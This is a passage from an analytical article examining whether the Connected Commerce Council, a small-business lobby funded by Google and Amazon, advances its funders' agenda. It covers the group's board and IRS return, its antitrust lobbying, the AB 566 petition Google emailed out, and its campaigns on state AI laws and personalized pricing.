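The board has seven voting directors, including Ward and Retzlaff. Four others, a majority, run small businesses: Stella Crewse, the plumbing executive; Mimi Striplin, who founded a jewelry company in Charleston; Salil Gandhi, whose firm helps health professionals reach patients; and Andreea Matei, whose platform gets brands into the media. The seventh, Marlene Romo Flores, is marketing director of Salons by JC, a salon franchise. According to the return, Ward and Retzlaff each work 40 hours a week and the others five, so Ward and Retzlaff probably propose most positions and the others approve them.

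Romo Flores also belongs to the 2016 class of Facebook's small-business council, according to the Connected Commerce Council staff page. At least two earlier directors belonged to the same program, which gives owners special access to Facebook's staff and products. Facebook appears to have stopped funding the Council years ago, so the connection now matters less to who controls the Council. But it suggests that the Council found some of its directors among people a platform had already selected.

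In its IRS return, the Council counted all seven directors as independent, which cannot be right. Under the IRS instructions, a director is not independent if the organization pays them as an employee, or if they or a relative had a business transaction with it that the return must disclose. Retzlaff earned $400,000 as executive director. The Council also disclosed its payments to Forward Strategies, a contractor it linked to an unnamed "director." The correct number is six if that director is Retzlaff, and probably five if it is someone else. The error looks like carelessness, since the Council disclosed both payments in the same return. The Council has no written conflict-of-interest policy and asks staff and directors to report conflicts during meetings.

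The test for whether a director is independent is mainly about money the director receives from the Council, so a Google employee who took nothing from the Council could pass it. Even a correct count of independent directors would therefore not show whether they are independent of Google and Amazon.

Retzlaff is the only employee listed on the Council's return. The Council's staff page gives the other five people's titles but not their employers. Rob Ellsworth, the vice president of government affairs, previously co-founded a political consulting firm whose clients included Fortune 500 companies and trade associations. Kristin Rae, the "seller policy expert," owns a travel-bag brand. If outside firms employ some of the staff, the people who draft the Council's positions may also work for other clients.

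Owners have also had advisory roles. In 2019 the Council appointed a seven-person President's Council, charged with "informing and shaping 3C's priorities and programming," according to its announcement, *3C Launches President's Council*. The announcement called the members small business leaders, but one was Aerica Banks, a patent policy analyst at Google. The group's stated goals concerned training, events and an online community, so her seat is poor evidence that Google shaped the Council's policy. The Council's website now lists a Small Business Advisory Board. Its duties are unclear, but it can only advise unless the rules have changed since the return.

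### Antitrust

The Council took its position on regulation before it had many members to consult. It was two or three months old in August 2018, when it sent the Federal Trade Commission the comments with Jonathan Potter's name in the metadata. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the comments included an unnamed business owner's complaint that the politicians who had questioned Mark Zuckerberg knew very little about how Facebook advertising works. A group that new is more likely to have started with a view and looked for owners who shared it than to have formed its view by consulting owners, though this owner may well have been sincere.

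By 2022 the Council was lobbying on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S. 2992) through lobbyists with Republican ties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Majority Group on behalf of Connected Commerce Council* lists Jeffrey Miller and Jonathan Hiler, a former legislative affairs director for Vice President Mike Pence, as lobbyists on the bill. Miller, who was close to House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy, also lobbied for Amazon between 2019 and 2022, with an emphasis on antitrust, according to *Amazon*, a report by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Amazon's lobbyists listed S. 2992 on 41 disclosure reports during the 2021–2022 Congress.

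Sharing a lobbyist gave Amazon and the Council an easy way to coordinate, but it does not mean that Amazon gave the Council instructions, since lobbyists often have several clients who want the same thing. The two also worked together in public. In 2022, Amazon and Google encouraged their users to sign a petition that the Council had drafted against the antitrust bills, according to The Markup.

The Council has continued its campaign. When senators reintroduced the bill in June 2026, Retzlaff said it should be abandoned "for a third — and hopefully final — time" (Connected Commerce Council, *3C Expresses Disappointment at AICOA's Reintroduction*, 2026). A year earlier, the Council opposed the remedies the Justice Department wanted in its search monopoly case against Google, arguing that dismantling Google's integrated services would hurt small businesses.

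That position is in tension with the Council's 2020 argument to the House that small businesses benefit when Google and Facebook compete for their advertising. More competition in search could benefit them in the same way, though an owner who depends on Google might reasonably fear the disruption more. Both views of what was good for small businesses were plausible, and the Council chose the one that suited its funder.

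### The petition Google sent out

AB 566 was meant to let Californians use a single browser setting to tell businesses not to sell or share their personal information. They already had this right, but usually had to exercise it one website at a time. The bill affected Google both as the maker of Chrome, the most widely used browser, and as a seller of targeted advertising.

Google had fought a similar bill in 2024. It emailed businesses that had taken part in its training program, Grow with Google, and argued that the bill would make it more expensive for them to sell their products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, saying that developers should address such design questions before regulators did.

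In April 2025 Google emailed small-business owners again, this time saying that AB 566 would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers" and asking them to sign the Council's petition. Navah Hopkins, a recipient who lived in Rhode Island, told The Markup that the message was misleading. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, learned about the emails from a reporter. He said his office had received no signatures or outreach from small-business owners.

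The Council also campaigned openly. Retzlaff wrote to legislators that small businesses would lose customer data and that their websites would cost more to run. In August the Council held an online press conference with two California owners, who said the bill would stop them from sending targeted ads to people who opted out. That was a fair concern. Michelle Mak, who owns the baby store Mewl Baby, raised a weaker one about customers who wanted discounts but not weekly emails. The new setting opts users out of having their data sold or shared, not out of a shop's emails.

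Before the final vote, Lowenthal delayed the bill's effective date until 2027 and added liability protection for browser companies. The Assembly approved the amended bill 57 to 3 on September 11, according to LegiScan's *CA AB566*. Newsom signed it in October, and it takes effect January 1, 2027, as the law firm Orrick reported in *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025).

Under the liability protection, a browser maker that complies is not responsible for websites' violations, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. This helps Google but not a baby store. It is not known who asked for the protection, and Lowenthal credited only "colleagues and stakeholders." The Council's main objections, about lost data and more expensive websites, also apply to the final law.

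Google and the Council clearly worked together on this petition, but it is unclear whose idea it was. Google found the signers through its own mailing list, so their signatures would have shown little about what the Council's supporters wanted.

Not every small-business group agreed with the campaign. Bianca Blomquist is California director of Small Business Majority, which represents 85,000 small businesses. She was skeptical of the email she received from Google in 2024, saying most people she talks to worry more about their data being shared than about extra buttons on a screen. She also said owners often support or oppose legislation "without having an understanding of what it does."

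### AI laws

The Council's AI Policy Playbook, from July 2026, asks for a single national framework that would override state AI laws. It also wants rules that are proportionate to risk, adapt as the technology changes, come with clear guidance and protect small firms' ability to use AI. On the playbook's website, the Council counts more than 1,000 state and local AI bills in 2025 and nearly 100 laws adopted by 38 states, and argues that small businesses lack the legal staff to keep up. The count does not show how many of those laws would affect a shop that uses AI to edit photographs or answer customers.

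In its 2025 *RFI Response* to the White House science office, the Council said more specifically that Colorado's rules would make a business pay for outside bias audits if it used AI to screen more than 2,000 resumes a year. The Council called this "not a particularly large number," but it averages more than five a day, and few plumbers or jewelry makers are likely to receive that many.

In the same comments, the Council objected to audits for AI developers and to proposals to make them list every copyrighted work used to train a model. Neither requirement would apply to a shop that only uses AI. The Council argued that developers would pass the costs on to small customers, which is plausible. But its position would most directly benefit AI developers, including Google and Amazon.

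Other business groups take the same view. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a national AI framework, and both the Council and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed it. Like the Council, the Chamber warned in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) that differing state laws could deprive small businesses of useful tools. The Chamber also speaks for large companies, so its agreement does not show what small businesses think.

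Ward has held this position since at least January 2019, when he and the leaders of two other small-business groups published an article calling for one national privacy law, arguing that small firms could not afford to follow a different law in each state. However, the Council's support for national rules seems to depend on their content. Its home page has featured an article by the owner of an African foods shop who had lobbied against a federal privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act.

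### Personalized pricing

The Council's 2026 campaigns on pricing are only partly about AI. Companies can use AI to estimate what each customer will pay, but they can also adjust prices with much simpler software.

California's AB 2564 would have banned retailers from setting customized prices using personal information gathered by tracking shoppers. Its definition was technology-neutral, according to the March 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2564* (2026), so it regulated pricing rather than AI itself. The version the committee analyzed still allowed retailers to offer discounts if they published the criteria and gave the discount to everyone who met them.

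The Council opposed the bill. In the Council's *California Small Businesses Breathe Sigh of Relief at Failure of Bill* (2026), Kerry Mellin, the owner of EaZyHold, said the company offers discounts on items that customers leave in their online carts. Mellin said the bill would have required EaZyHold to tell all customers how to get those discounts, and that the company would probably have stopped offering them. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies* that the bill would have allowed discounts for abandoned carts.

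Both could be right if the final bill allowed the discounts but made shops disclose them. Mellin's objection makes commercial sense, because shoppers who know they can get a coupon by abandoning their carts will do so. The Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 14, but it died in the Assembly without a final vote.

The Council's statement left out a small-business argument for the bill. According to the committee's analysis, smaller firms can't afford vast sets of customer data and would fall further behind if this kind of pricing spread. A group concerned only with small businesses would have had to weigh that risk against the loss of some coupons.

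New York's One Fair Price Act is closer to an AI law. It would ban companies from using personal data to set individualized prices by algorithm and require them to disclose automated pricing, but would allow coupons and loyalty programs, according to the law firm Olshan's *Posts tagged One Fair Price Act*. The legislature passed it in June 2026. At an October meeting in the Bronx, the Council asked for clarification and amendments because the exceptions might not cover some legitimate promotions. The Connected Commerce Council's *Bronx Small Businesses Meet with New York Lawmakers* (2026) accepts the need for safeguards against "harmful surveillance pricing" and does not call for a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on the bill, according to WAMC's *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026).

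The Federal Trade Commission's August 2026 proposal would require clear disclosure of personalized pricing where consumers reasonably expect that their data will not affect the price, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The proposal would not ban the practice, and it applies with or without AI. The Connected Commerce Council asked the Commission not to hold personalized discounts to the same standards, and to distinguish software that tracks market conditions from software that uses data about individual customers.

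The Council also asked the Commission to consider how much a merchant knows about and controls the marketplaces and advertising systems it uses. This would protect small merchants, and it could shift responsibility toward the companies that run those systems, including Google and Amazon. The Council did not ask for that shift, but of all its requests in these campaigns, this one fits least well with the idea that it only protects its funders.

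### Funders' agenda or shared interests

Many owners have their own reasons to support the Council's positions. Michael Salvatore told the Council's October 2026 meeting in Chicago that digital tools had helped him grow from one bike shop to five. Sarah Wells, whose company sells bags for breast pumps, appears on the playbook's website as a user of AI from both Google and Amazon. In September 2026 Texas moved to end its tax on the fees that sellers pay to marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay and Etsy. The Council's *Texas Small Businesses Celebrate the End of Tax on Online Marketplace Fees* (2026) welcomed the change. Sellers had reason to support it without any prompting from Amazon, because it would save them money.

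But Amazon also gains when selling on its site costs less. Cases like this fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right. A better test is an issue on which small businesses and the funders want different things, such as the Amazon fees that the toy seller Molson Hart complained about to Congress. The Council opposed a tax on marketplace fees, but there is no sign that it has campaigned for lower fees. There is also no known case in which it opposed Google or Amazon on a bill.

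The Council's defenders could argue that few associations attack their sponsors and that unhappy owners can turn to other groups. By 2021 several merchant groups had formed a national coalition to push for tougher antitrust laws against Amazon, and owners can also turn to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that the Council helps small businesses mainly when their interests match its funders'.

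Google and Amazon could get this result without giving orders, by funding people who already agreed with them. The Council could then recruit owners who agreed too, as it does when it looks for Amazon sellers who see the current market as good for their business. Everyone involved could be sincere, and the owners would still have little say over which issues the Council took up. The AB 566 petition is harder to explain this way, because Google itself sent it out and chose who received it.
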